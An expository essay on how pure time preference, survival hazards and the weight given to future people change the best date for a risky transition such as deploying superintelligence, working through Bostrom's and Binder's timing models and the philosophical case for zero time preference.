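# How discounting the future and future people changes the best date for a risky technological transition

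## The timing problem and the different reasons to discount

A technological transition here means a one-time step that either succeeds and brings a lasting better state or fails catastrophically. The usual recent example is deploying superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence far beyond human ability. A large geoengineering scheme could be another. It might permanently remove much of the danger from climate change, but a botched one might itself be a disaster. The problem of optimal timing is how long to prepare before taking such a step. Preparation makes the step safer, but in the meantime people still face every other danger and go without the benefits of the better state.

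The best date for the transition depends partly on facts, such as how quickly preparation lowers the risk, and partly on how much weight future welfare should get. The word "discounting" confuses the second question because writers use it for at least four different things. People who care less about the future will want an earlier transition in some cases but not in others.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, likens the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient might live several more months, with a small daily risk of a fatal attack that adds up over time. Surgery carries a much larger risk of death during the operation, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. A more skilful surgeon may also become available later. The patient must therefore decide both whether and when to have the operation. That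 decision depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, the prospects of a better surgeon, how much better life would be after a cure, and the patient's discount rate for future years of life. Bostrom uses this analogy in place of Russian roulette, which anyone can safely decline to play.

In the model, the transition risk, p(t), is the probability of catastrophe if the transition happens at date t. In the simplest case, it falls at a constant rate r during preparation. If r is 10% a year, a risk of 20% today falls to about 7.4% after ten years. The background hazard is the yearly rate of loss from all other causes. It is h0 before a successful transition and h1, usually much lower, after it. The quality ratio, q1/q0, is the value of a year after success divided by the value of a year before it. These quantities determine a risk threshold, p*. Going ahead is better than waiting when the transition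 risk is at or below p*. Bostrom grants that systems may spread gradually through the economy, with no single moment of launch, but he expects the same trade-off to apply.

### State risk and step risk

The two dangers in the model behave differently over time. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, defines a state risk as one that comes with being in a particular state, and a step risk (or transition risk) as one that comes from moving to a new state. The distinction appears to go back to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

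A state risk grows with the time spent in the state. If nobody can deflect asteroids, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year for it to happen. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to about 1% over ten years, 9.5% over a century and 39% over five centuries. This is a standing reason to leave a dangerous state early.

A step risk arises only once the step begins, and its size does not generally depend on how long the step takes. By itself, it is no reason to hurry or to delay. The case for delay depends entirely on the risk, p(t), falling over time. If p(t) stayed at 20% however long people prepared, and nothing else changed, then a step worth taking at all would be worth taking at once, since waiting would add state risk without any benefit.

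Natural risks tend to be state risks, and risks from human activity are more often step risks, but there are exceptions. The danger from existing nuclear arsenals is man-made, but it accumulates year by year like the danger from asteroids, so it belongs in h0.

### Four things that go by the name of discounting

*Pure time preference* is the yearly rate, ρ (many authors write δ), at which welfare counts for less solely because it comes later. Someone with a positive ρ would rather cure a headache this year than an identical one next year, even if both cures were certain and the sufferers equally well off. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that comparisons between actions with permanent effects are usually extremely sensitive to ρ.

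The *falling marginal value of consumption* is a reason to discount future goods and money. If people in the future are richer, an extra unit of consumption will benefit them less than it would benefit someone now. This reasoning doesn't imply that their welfare matters less.

The *chance of not surviving* is a reason to discount future welfare, because that welfare may never come about. Hazard-based discounting multiplies future welfare by the probability that someone survives to enjoy it, and does not reduce it further for coming later. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, describe this as the most widely accepted reason for discounting. Their example is the economist Nicholas Stern, whose 2007 review of climate policy assumed a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year and used that as his entire rate for discounting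 welfare. His rate therefore includes no pure time preference, although economists normally use the welfare discount rate to represent it.

Two errors are easy to make with hazards. The first is counting the same danger twice. A person may want good things early because she might not live to enjoy them later, but Bostrom points out that if a model already includes mortality, that motive must not be added to the discount rate as well. The second is discounting for dangers that the decision itself creates. Beard and Kaczmarek, following the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, restrict the discount rate to risk that does not depend on the choice at hand. Risk that the choice creates must be counted as all the welfare that would be lost. So p(t) never belongs in a discount rate. The background hazard is harder to classify, because a successful transition changes it from h0 to h1, and survival probabilities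 for later years then depend on the date chosen.

*Lower weight for people not yet born* depends on who enjoys the welfare, not when. Suppose two people are alive in 2090, one born in 2020 and the other in 2060. Pure time preference gives their welfare in that year equal weight. A view that favours people already alive gives more weight to the welfare of the person born in 2020. It may also give that person's welfare in 2030 and 2090 equal weight, whereas a positive ρ gives less weight to their welfare in 2090.

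### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually combine pure time preference and the growth argument in a single formula. They name it after Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper on saving began the modern theory, although Beard and Kaczmarek observe that the formula does not appear there. (Ramsey himself thought that ρ ought to be zero.) The formula is

consumption discount rate = ρ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per head, and η is the consumption elasticity of utility. If consumption rises by 1%, the welfare from one more unit of consumption falls by about η%. Formally, η = −c·u″(c)/u′(c), where c is consumption and u(c) is the welfare it yields.

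The rule follows from the standard framework, which Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* sets out. A planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each time, multiplies it by a weight for that time, and sums over all times. One more unit of consumption at time t adds the marginal welfare u′(c) multiplied by the weight. The weight shrinks at the rate ρ, and marginal welfare shrinks at the rate ηg, because consumption grows at the rate g and each 1 per cent rise in consumption lowers marginal welfare by η per cent. The value of the extra unit therefore shrinks at the rate ρ + ηg.

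William Nordhaus, another climate economist, had discussed the value η = 3. Stern and his co-author Taylor replied that at this value a transfer from a wealthy person to someone with a fifth of the wealth would do good even if more than 99% of the money were lost. This is correct, since a unit of money would be worth 5³, or 125, times as much to the poorer person. Most people do not endorse transfers that wasteful, which is some reason to doubt so high a value.

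Greaves reports that Stern's discount rate of 1.4% comes from a ρ of 0.1%, growth of 1.3% and an η of 1, while Nordhaus's 5% comes from a ρ of 1%, growth of 2% and an η of 2. According to Greaves, their well-known disagreement over how much to spend on climate change comes almost entirely from the gap between these rates. Pure time preference accounts for only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points, and the growth term accounts for the other 2.7.

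This matters for timing because the growth term does not belong in a calculation about welfare or lives. If ρ is zero, η is 2 and consumption grows 2% a year, then after a century people consume about 7.4 times as much as now, and an extra dollar does about a fifty-fifth of the good it would do today. It is therefore right to count 55 of those dollars as one of today's, but it would be a mistake to discount lives the same way. One death now would then outweigh 54 deaths a century from now, even though a ρ of zero gives no weight to when a death occurs. If later people do live better, the model should give each year of their lives a higher value (a higher q1, if the transition is the cause), which raises the stakes.

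Only ρ, the survival probabilities and the weight given to future people therefore remain as possible discounts on welfare.

### How exponential weights fall

At a constant discount rate ρ, one unit of welfare t years from now has the weight e^(−ρt), which falls by the same fraction each year. The weights at three rates are as follows.

| Years from now | 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
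| 50 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.050 |
| 500 | 0.61 | 0.0067 | 0.0000003 |

The weight depends only on the product of rate and time, so 50 years at 1% and 500 years at 0.1% give the same weight. Over a career, the columns differ by a factor of about four. Over 500 years, the gap is far larger. At 3%, the rate Bostrom treats as "medium", one unit of welfare today counts as much as about three million units then.

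The formula is the same whatever the reason for discounting, but its meaning depends on that reason. If the 0.1% rate is an extinction hazard, the 0.90 in the table is the probability that humanity survives another century, and better protection against asteroids or war would raise it. If the rate is pure time preference, the 0.90 is a judgement about value, which such protection would not change.

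The discount weights over all future time add up to 1/ρ, so an endless stream of one unit of welfare a year is worth 1,000 units at a discount rate of 0.1%, 100 at 1%, and about 33 at 3%. Someone who discounts at 3% therefore values a constant, permanent improvement only as much as about 33 undiscounted years of it.

With exponential weights, the relative weight of two future years depends only on the gap between them. A planner who decides today on a transition in twenty years will therefore not want a different date ten years from now merely because time has passed, though she may well want one if she has learned something new.

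### Who counts

Bostrom distinguishes two views on whose welfare should decide the date. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who already exist count, though philosophers also use the term for a wider family of theories. On the impersonal view, everyone's welfare counts equally, including that of people who will exist only if humanity survives.

The choice between them changes what the background hazard measures. For people alive now, it is the risk of their own deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom's round figure of 40 remaining years for the average person corresponds to a hazard of about 2.5% a year. The impersonal view also counts these deaths as losses, but new people will keep being born unless humanity goes extinct, so the background hazard for humanity is the risk of extinction. That risk is far smaller, at 0.1% a year on Stern's assumption.

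In the earlier example, the transition risk is 20% now and 7.4% after ten years of preparation. Making the transition today gives humanity, and each living person, an 80% chance of reaching the better state. Waiting ten years raises humanity's chance to about 92%, but lowers the average living person's chance to about 72%, because more than a fifth of those alive today would die before the attempt. The delay is therefore better on one view and worse on the other, even with no discount rate applied.

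The standard economic framework is little help in choosing between them because it takes the size of the population as given, and a decision that may end in extinction can change that size. Greaves warns that using the framework where the population can vary would commit one to total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare.

Whose welfare counts is a separate question from how much to discount welfare that comes later. One can count only existing people and still give their distant years full weight, or count everyone who will ever live and discount them all at 3%. The positions to compare are zero time preference, positive time preference, discounting only for the chance of not surviving, counting only people who already exist, and giving future people partial weight. Each implies a best date for the transition in the same model, where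 the transition becomes less risky over time while background hazards continue.

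## How a discount rate enters the choice of date

The simplest version of the timing problem has no time preference in it. Bostrom, reviewing earlier work, describes it as a minimalist model and attributes it to Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021). In this model, the state after a successful transition is so valuable that nothing before it matters by comparison, so humanity's only aim is to get there. It can fail in two ways. Some other disaster may cause extinction first, at the background rate h0, or the transition itself may go wrong, with probability p(t). The chance of avoiding both is

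S(t) = e^(−h0·t) × (1 − p(t))

The first factor, the chance of surviving until date t, shrinks by the proportion h0 each year. The second, the chance that the transition succeeds, grows as preparation continues. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of success grows proportionally faster than the chance of surviving shrinks, and the best date comes when the two rates are equal.

The rate that matters is the proportional rise in the chance of success, not the proportional fall in the risk. If the risk falls by 10% every year, a rule that compared this 10% with a hazard of 0.1% would never allow the transition. But the proportional rise in the chance of success shrinks as the risk falls. When the risk falls from 50% to 45%, the chance of success rises from 50% to 55%, a proportional rise of 10%. When the risk falls from 1% to 0.9%, the chance of success rises from 99% to 99.1%, a proportional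 rise of only about 0.1%, which a background hazard of 0.1% a year cancels out.

In symbols, a risk that falls at the constant rate r makes the chance of success grow at the rate r·p/(1 − p). Setting this equal to h0 gives the risk threshold:

p* = h0 / (h0 + r)

A yearly fall of 10% corresponds to a continuous rate r of 0.105. At that rate, with h0 at 0.1%, the threshold is 0.94%.

As long as the hazard h0 stays above some positive level, humanity should eventually make the transition, however dangerous it is, because such a hazard makes extinction certain in the end and any chance of success is better than that. There is also a limit to how long a wait can be worthwhile, however fast safety improves. Going ahead today succeeds with probability 1 − p0, where p0 is today's risk. Waiting t years succeeds with probability at most e^(−h0·t), even if the transition becomes perfectly safe in the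 meantime. At a risk of 50% and a hazard of 0.1% a year, a wait of more than 693 years is therefore never worthwhile.

An actor who cares mainly about its own survival will usually have a higher h0 than humanity. A government with a 1% chance of destruction each year has a threshold of 8.7%, about nine times humanity's. Binder's model therefore allows a form of risk compensation. A new safety technique might bring the risk down to the government's threshold while leaving it well above humanity's. Without the technique, though, ordinary progress would eventually have brought the risk down to 8.7%, and the government would have gone ahead then. The technique therefore does harm only if the government would otherwise have lost its chance before that point, perhaps because others had stopped it.

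Binder's rule is one case of a more general rule that Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, find in evolutionary biology, psychology, economics and machine learning. The general rule is to wait while the reward's proportional growth rate exceeds the discount rate, and act when the two are equal. In one of their examples, a reward starts at zero and grows by the same amount each year. Its proportional growth rate after t years is 1/t, so someone with a discount rate of 5% should collect it after 20 years. If the reward instead grew at a constant 6% a year, that person would have no best date, because waiting longer would always be better. A chance of success can't grow like that because it can't exceed 100%, so Binder's model always gives a date.

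Tannira and Bettencourt attribute the discount rate to both impatience and the hazard of never collecting the reward, while Binder's model includes only the hazard.

### Adding time preference and the value of life before the transition

Binder's model gives no value to the years before the transition and has no discount rate ρ. Bostrom includes both in the appendices to his paper, where the hazards are death rates for people now alive. The same equations apply to humanity as a whole if the hazards are extinction rates.

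The years before the transition come first. A year of life has the value q0. Seen from today, a year at time s is worth q0 multiplied by the chance of surviving until then, e^(−h0·s), and by the weight that time preference gives it, e^(−ρs). The two multiply to e^(−(h0 + ρ)s). If the transition never happened, the whole stream would be worth

A = q0 / (h0 + ρ)

A transition at date t leaves only the part of this stream before t, which is worth A × (1 − e^(−(h0 + ρ)t)).

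After a successful transition, a year has the value q1 and the hazard is h1. Valued at the moment of success, the stream is worth

C = q1 / (h1 + ρ)

If a successful transition gave people a life expectancy of 1,400 years at today's quality, that life would be valued at 1,400 years with no time preference, and at about 33 years with a rate of time preference (ρ) of 3% a year.

To get the prize, people must survive until t and the transition must succeed, and time preference reduces its value for arriving late. The expected value of making the transition at t is therefore

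V(t) = A × (1 − e^(−(h0 + ρ)t)) + e^(−(h0 + ρ)t) × (1 − p(t)) × C

To find the best date, consider what a little more delay would gain and lose. Per year of delay, people gain the value of another year of present life, q0. They also gain from the fall in risk, which is worth r·p·C. Against this, the expected prize, (1 − p)·C, loses value at the rate h0 because some people (or humanity as a whole) won't survive to receive it, and at the rate ρ because it comes later. At the best date the gains and losses balance:

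q0 + r·p·C = (h0 + ρ) × (1 − p) × C

Differentiating V(t) and setting the result to zero gives the same equation, since e^(−(h0 + ρ)t) multiplies every term and cancels. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = [h0 + ρ − (q0/q1)(h1 + ρ)] / (h0 + ρ + r)

Since p(t) = p0·e^(−rt), the risk reaches this level at

t* = (1/r) × ln(p0/p*)

The gains from delay exceed the losses only while the risk is above the threshold p*. Because the risk only falls, there is a single best date, when the risk reaches p*. If the initial risk p0 is already at or below p*, the best date is now.

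Suppose people have 40 years left on average and no time preference, a successful transition would give them 1,400 years of life at today's quality, and the risk of failure falls by 10% a year. At a risk of 50%, a year's delay gains one year of present life and about 74 years from the lower risk. It loses about 17.5 years, because 2.5% of people die while waiting for a prize with an expected value of 700 years, so waiting is clearly better. At a risk of 18.6%, the gain and the loss are both about 28.5 years, and below that level delay no longer helps.

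### Now or never, and now or later

The threshold is easier to interpret as the product of two terms:

p* = (1 − A/C) × (h0 + ρ)/(h0 + ρ + r)

The first term, 1 − A/C, is the highest risk worth taking if the only alternative is never to make the transition. For the people in the example, it is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%, the figure Bostrom gives for a choice between making the transition immediately and never making it.

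The second term adjusts for the option of waiting, and in the example it is about 19%. Multiplying the two terms gives 18.6%. Someone could be right to accept a 97% risk in a now-or-never choice but refuse anything above 18.6% when a year's work would cut the risk by a tenth. A high now-or-never figure doesn't justify going ahead soon unless safety progress is very slow.

If there is no safety progress, r is zero and the second term equals one. The only choice is between now and never, and time preference can reverse the answer. With a ρ of 3%, the now-or-never limit for the same people falls from 97% to 44%. At a constant risk of 50%, they should therefore go ahead immediately if they have no time preference, but never if they discount at 3%.

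### When the prize is very large, time preference acts like extra hazard

The first of two results that follow from these formulas concerns very large prizes. (Both results are derivations from the model, so they hold only as far as its assumptions do.)

As the prize grows relative to the value of staying in the present state, A/C shrinks towards zero and the threshold approaches

p* = (h0 + ρ) / (h0 + ρ + r)

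This is Binder's threshold with h0 + ρ in place of h0. The background hazard and time preference affect the date only through their sum, so someone who knows the chosen date, r and p0 can calculate that sum but not its two parts. Humanity, with a hazard of 0.1% and a ρ of 2.4%, would choose the same date as existing people with a death rate of 2.5% and no time preference. If the risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year, that date is about 9.1 years away.

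Discounting likewise shortens the longest wait that could be worthwhile. With a very large prize, a starting risk of 50% and an extinction hazard of 0.1%, no rate of safety progress can justify waiting more than 693 years when ρ is zero, or more than about 22 years when ρ is 3%.

Expecting slow safety progress can also look like impatience, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of h0 + ρ to r. In the humanity example, a ρ of 3% raises the threshold from 0.94% to 22.7%. A planner with no time preference would have the same threshold if she expected the risk to fall by only about 0.34% a year. Tannira and Bettencourt make the general point that an observer cannot distinguish slower growth in a reward from faster discounting. Willingness to accept a large transition risk is therefore weak evidence that someone cares little about the future, since she may instead expect further preparation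 to help little.

The formula also shows why even an infinite prize doesn't justify accepting unlimited risk. A bigger prize increases the value lost to hazard and lateness with each year of waiting, but it increases the benefit of each year's safety progress in the same proportion. Once the prize is large, making it a thousand times larger hardly moves the best date. Bostrom draws the same conclusion from his version of the limit.

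Whether a prize counts as very large, however, depends on ρ. With no time preference, length alone can make it very large, because a future that lasts a million years is worth a million years. With a positive ρ, extra length can add only a limited amount of value. At 3%, humanity's present state, with its 0.1% hazard, is worth about 32.3 years, and a future of the same quality with no hazard is worth about 33.3, only 3% more. For someone who discounts at that rate, a prize can be very large only if life after the transition is far better than life now, and the equivalence of hazard and time preference holds only in that case.

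### When impatience brings the date forward and when it pushes it back

The second result is the exact condition under which a higher ρ means an earlier date. It does so only if

q1/q0 > 1 + (h0 − h1)/r

A higher ρ makes the best date later if the quality ratio is below this level, and has no effect on the date if the ratio equals this level.

The derivation is short. In the formula for p*, raising ρ by some small amount adds that whole amount to the denominator and the fraction 1 − q0/q1 of it to the numerator. This raises p* only if 1 − q0/q1 is greater than p* itself. Substituting the formula for p* and rearranging gives the condition above. A higher threshold means an earlier date, because the risk takes less time to fall to it. (If today's risk is below the threshold at both discount rates, the best date is now in either case, and ρ makes no difference.)

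The intermediate step, 1 − q0/q1 > p*, also explains the result. It is the same as

(1 − p*) × q1 > q0

The left side is the expected quality of life immediately after a transition at the threshold risk, counting failure as zero. The right side is the quality of life without the transition. If the left side is larger, the transition raises expected welfare immediately, and impatient people want that gain sooner. If the left side is smaller, the transition lowers expected welfare at first, because people may die, and makes up for the loss later by lengthening the survivors' lives. Impatient people give less weight to that later gain, so they wait for a lower risk.

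In the earlier example, with a risk of 18.6% and no time preference, a year's delay gained about 28.5 years and lost about the same, so that was the best moment to go ahead. Only one of the years gained was the extra year of present life, and the rest came from the lower risk. At a ρ of 3%, the prize shrinks from 1,400 years to about 33, but the extra year of present life keeps its full value. Delay now gains 1.64 years, one from present life and 0.64 from the lower risk, and loses 1.46. Since delay gains more than it loses, going ahead at that moment would now be too early.

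Now suppose life after the transition is ten times as good. At the same risk of 18.6% and a ρ of 3%, a year's delay gains about 7.4 years of life at present quality and loses about 14.6, so the best date has already passed.

Bostrom observes that discounting delays the transition when quality is equal and hastens it when the difference in quality is large enough. The condition gives the threshold for "large enough", which is often low and depends on how fast safety improves. For people whose death rate would fall from 1 in 40 to 1 in 1,400, the quality ratio must exceed 1.23 if the transition risk falls 10% a year, and 3.42 if it falls 1% a year.

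A quality ratio of 2 lies between these levels, so discounting should shorten the best wait in one case and lengthen it in the other, as it does in Bostrom's tables. At a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait falls from 7.7 to 6.7 to 5.7 years as ρ rises from 1.5% to 3% to 5%. At a starting risk of 80% and progress of 1% a year, the same increases in ρ lengthen it from 21.9 to 27.1 to 31.4 years.

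The difference comes from the two terms of the threshold. A higher ρ lowers the now-or-never limit when quality is the same or only moderately better, and it raises the adjustment for waiting. If safety progress is slow, the adjustment is close to one and has little room to rise, so the fall in the now-or-never limit outweighs the rise in the adjustment. The adjustment has plenty of room to rise if progress is fast.

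ρ itself does not appear in the condition. Within this model, then, discounting works in the same direction at every rate. If a ρ of 1% delays the transition, 5% delays it further. In the extreme, the threshold approaches 1 − q0/q1, which is 90% at a quality ratio of 10, 50% at a ratio of 2, and zero at equal quality. Someone who cared about nothing beyond the next moment would accept a 90% risk of death for an immediate tenfold improvement, and no risk at all for a longer life of the same quality.

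Models with more economic detail can also show both effects. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs economic growth from transformative AI against extinction risk. It calls a higher rate of time preference "a double-edged sword" when the trade-off is not one-sided.

### A worked example

The dates below assume a transition risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. In the rows for humanity, the background hazard is 0.1% a year. In the rows for existing people, the death rate is 1 in 40 before the transition and 1 in 1,400 after it. The figure in brackets is the transition risk on the best date. The second row assumes that a successful transition eliminates the risk of extinction but leaves quality of life unchanged.

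| Who counts, and what success brings | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | Quality ratio at which the effect of ρ changes direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, very large prize | 37.7 years (0.9%) | 15.8 years (9.5%) | 7.5 years (22.7%) | 1.01 |
| Humanity, safer but no better | 37.7 years (0.9%) | 38.6 years (0.9%) | 40.1 years (0.7%) | 1.01 |
| Existing people, equal quality | 9.4 years (18.6%) | 10.1 years (17.3%) | 11.3 years (15.1%) | 1.23 |
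| Existing people, ten times the quality | 9.1 years (19.1%) | 6.9 years (24.2%) | 4.1 years (32.4%) | 1.23 |

The entry for existing people at equal quality and a ρ of 3% serves as a check on the method. The numerator of p* is 0.055 − 0.0307 = 0.0243 and the denominator is 0.055 + 0.1054 = 0.1604, so the threshold is 15.1%. The starting risk is 3.3 times as high. The natural logarithm of 3.3 is about 1.19, and dividing that by 0.1054 gives 11.3 years.

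Without time preference, the two rows for humanity have the same best date, because a future with no extinction risk is very valuable even if life in it is no better. At 3%, the dates are more than 32 years apart. Much of that gap comes from the first small improvement in quality of life. If the transition makes humanity safe and also makes life 10% better, the best date at 3% is about 27.6 years away, and if it makes life twice as good, 13.8 years away. A switching point of 1.01 means that, for humanity, discounting favours an earlier transition unless the benefit consists almost entirely of safety.

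The switching point is higher for existing people because the transition would lower their yearly risk of death by more than two percentage points, whereas it can lower humanity's risk of extinction by at most a tenth of a point.

Discounting also narrows the gap between the best date for humanity and the best date for existing people. With no discounting, humanity's best date with a very large prize is almost 29 years later than the best date for existing people who expect a tenfold improvement. At a discount rate of 3%, it is about three and a half years later. The gap narrows because the discount rate is added to both the hazard and the death rate. A hazard of 0.1% and a death rate of 2.5% differ by a factor of 25, but adding 3% to each gives 3.1% and 5.5%. If people discount heavily and all expect a much better life after success, counting future generations therefore makes less difference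 to the best date.

The choice of date has a large effect on survival. Humanity has about a 95% chance of reaching the better state if the transition comes after 37.7 years, 89% after 15.8 years, and 77% after 7.5 years. A planner who expects a very large prize and has a ρ of 3% would give up 18 or 19 percentage points to reach the better state 30 years sooner. She would consider this worthwhile, while someone who puts no weight on lateness would consider it a serious mistake, even though they agree on every fact.

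These dates also depend on how fast safety improves. Take humanity with a very large prize again, and suppose the risk falls by only 1% a year. With no time preference, the best date is about 170 years away. With a ρ of 3%, it is today, because the starting risk of 50% is already below the threshold, which has risen to 76%. If the risk falls by half each year, the best date is 8.4 years away with no time preference and 3.5 years away with a ρ of 3%. If the risk falls by only 0.1% a year, even a planner with no time preference should go ahead within months, since the hazard of waiting almost cancels the benefit. The best wait is therefore longest when safety progress is slow but still well above the background hazard, and time preference changes the date most in those cases.

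### What the model assumes

The model treats the transition as a single event on a date that one decision-maker can choose. The transition either succeeds or fails, and failure means losing everything. The decision-maker maximises expected value, so 1,400 years of life count exactly 35 times as much as 40. Someone who gave less weight to the later years of a very long life, beyond any time preference, would usually accept less risk and wait longer. The model also assumes that the background hazard stays constant until the transition. If related technologies made the world more dangerous before then, waiting would do more harm.

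The constant rate of safety progress is a stronger assumption than it may look. The balance between gains and losses depends on how fast the risk is falling, so a change in r moves the threshold. Suppose researchers reduce the risk at a rate of 90% a year once a system exists and they can study it directly, but progress later slows permanently to 1% a year. For existing people with equal quality and no time preference, the threshold is about 1% during the fast period and about 69% after it. If the risk is between those levels when progress slows, the best plan is to wait through the whole fast period and go ahead as soon as it ends. The date then depends on when progress slows, so a moderate change in ρ doesn't move it. In Bostrom's later models, which divide progress into phases of this kind, a short pause is often best.

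The model also leaves out learning. It is set up so that everyone knows today's risk and exactly how it will change, which lets the decision-maker fix the date at the start. In practice, tests may show that a system is safer or more dangerous than people expected, so the right plan is a rule for responding to the results. The rule might mean going ahead early after good results and waiting much longer after bad ones, whereas a single date can only be an average of the two. Discounting still matters because it affects how much risk is acceptable after good results and how long it is worth waiting for another test.

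What people learn while waiting may also reduce the background danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI laboratory that can pause development to do safety research. The laboratory remains exposed to the hazards of its current state during the pause, but its research reduces both those hazards and the later ones. If the hazard falls at the rate m per month, a pause of δ months involves the same total exposure as (1 − e^(−mδ))/m months at the initial hazard. At 5% a month, a year's pause involves about nine months' worth of exposure. The timing model holds the hazard constant at h0, so it would give twelve months' worth and overstate the danger of the pause.

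## The case for zero time preference, and for waiting

In the worked example with a very large prize, humanity's best date was 37.7 years away at a ρ of zero and 7.5 years away at 3%. Planners who agree on every fact can therefore choose dates about thirty years apart, so they need a reason to prefer one value of ρ. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, reports that moral philosophers broadly agree the right value is zero, although he himself argues for a positive one.

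### The impartiality argument

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick gave the classic statement of zero time preference in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He held that, from a universal point of view, when people live makes no difference to the value of their happiness. Utilitarians should therefore care about posterity as much as about their contemporaries, except to the extent that they are less certain how their acts will affect later people, or whether those people will exist.

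Several economists also objected to pure time preference. Arthur Pigou blamed discounting on a faulty "telescopic faculty", which makes future pleasures look smaller than they are. Beard and Kaczmarek note that Pigou wanted the state to protect the future against this irrationality, though only "in some degree". Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. Roy Harrod wrote in 1948 that pure time preference was a polite name for rapacity.

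Ramsey had spoken differently a few years earlier, in a talk to a private society quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*. He said that the world will one day cool and everything will die, but that the present value of this at compound interest is "almost nothing". It is unclear whether he had changed his mind by 1928 or was only being more proper in print.

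These are mostly verdicts. The argument behind them is short:

1. Two equal amounts of welfare deserve equal weight unless some morally relevant difference separates them.
2. A difference in date is not, in itself, morally relevant.
3. Equal amounts of welfare that differ only in date therefore deserve equal weight, which means that ρ is zero.

Few people deny that unequal weight needs a reason. The dispute is over whether lateness can be one.

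Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares time with space. People usually live near their families, their patients and their fellow citizens, and they owe more to them than to strangers. Nobody concludes from this that people may care less about the effects of their acts at a rate of "n percent per yard". They owe more to their families because they are family, which is only correlated with distance. Parfit thinks a discount rate per year is no better justified.

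Tyler Cowen and Parfit, in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), make the same point by looking backwards. They ask the reader to imagine learning, at 21, that he will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. It would not comfort him to hear that his death was very far in the future when she made the choice. At a ρ of 1% a year, about 800 million deaths today would have counted for no more than one death in Cleopatra's time.

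Even a rate that looks negligible has this effect over a long enough period. Ramsey condemned discounting but also worked out its implications, using a rate of about three-quarters of one per cent a year as an illustration. This rate halves the weight of welfare every century. After 3,000 years, the weight has fallen by a factor of slightly more than a billion, so one death now would outweigh a billion deaths then. At 3%, this would take about 690 years.

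Some of the people who lose from discounting are alive today. *"Future generations" are already here* (2012), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, applies a 3% rate to generations 25 years apart. The lifetime welfare of people aged 50 or more then counts for twice as much as that of their children and four times as much as that of their grandchildren, many of whom have already been born. A defender of discounting could point out that everyone's welfare in any given year gets the same weight. The inequality appears when one compares whole lives, which is a natural comparison if people care about how their lives go as a whole.

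The most promising reply to the impartiality argument accepts that welfare is equally valuable at every date. Beard and Kaczmarek agree that calling present welfare better than future welfare would be absurd. They compare discounting to a parent's special concern for her own child, which doesn't require thinking the child's welfare is worth more than a stranger's. If people stand in some special relation to those near them in time, they might have reason to give those people's welfare more weight when they act. The impartiality argument is therefore stronger as an argument about value than about what people ought to do.

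### What Parfit separates from lateness

Parfit's appendix on the social discount rate goes through the usual arguments for discounting. He replies to most of them in the same two ways. He argues that a discount rate misdescribes the real reason for caring less about some later effect, and that it gives wrong answers because that reason does not grow stronger at a fixed rate every year. He had published a shorter version a year earlier as *Energy Policy and the Further Future*.

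Later effects are often less certain, and it is right to give less weight to predictions that are more likely to be false. Parfit imagines a policy that may cause deaths from escaped radiation. A death in 400 years may be much less likely than a death next year, because somebody may have invented a cure by then. But if the deaths do happen, they matter just as much. According to Parfit, a 5% discount rate makes one death next year count for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. (At 5% compounded annually, the figure is nearer 300 million, and it takes about 425 years to reach a billion, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number.) Someone who believes that a cure is likely should include that belief in the probability of death, where others can check it. Some distant effects are also quite predictable, such as the danger from nuclear waste, the permanent loss of a species, or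 the loss of all later human welfare through extinction.

The opportunity-cost argument for discounting is that people can use an early benefit to produce further benefits, for example by reinvesting a return. Parfit answers that we should then count those further benefits directly. Many goods also can't be reinvested. If a new airport destroys a beautiful stretch of countryside, losing next year's enjoyment of it is no worse than losing the same enjoyment in twenty years, because people couldn't have reinvested either.

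He grants that money now can pay for compensation later. Suppose a policy will cause genetic deformities, and a certain sum would compensate each victim. For a deformity in twenty years, the government might need to set aside only a tenth of that sum today. This makes the later deformity cheaper to compensate, but no less bad. If the government won't pay, perhaps because it cannot identify the victims, the lower cost is irrelevant. A failed transition is an extreme case, since it would leave nobody to compensate.

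The third reason, that later people will probably be richer, corresponds to the growth term of the Ramsey rule. Parfit adds that this reason doesn't apply to later people who turn out to be poor. John Broome's *Discounting the Future* argues that economists and philosophers appear to disagree largely because economists usually discount commodities, for sound reasons, while philosophers usually think about well-being.

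The timing model accounts for survival risks and better lives after success separately from ρ. If an early transition would also start compounding improvement, a planner should add the extra improvement to the value of the prize. A positive ρ is then an additional discount that needs its own justification.

Parfit treats two other arguments as beside the point. One is that a democratic government should discount because its voters do. He replies that this concerns whether a government may overrule a majority, not whether the majority is right. The other is that people owe more to their children than to remote descendants. Parfit thinks this may support some discount for kinship, but one that levels off, unlike discounting at a constant ρ. Effects on the fifteenth generation should hardly concern anyone more than effects on the sixteenth.

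### From impartiality to waiting

If the rate of pure time preference (ρ) is zero, benefits count the same whenever they arrive, so the only loss from delay that affects the best date is the background hazard.

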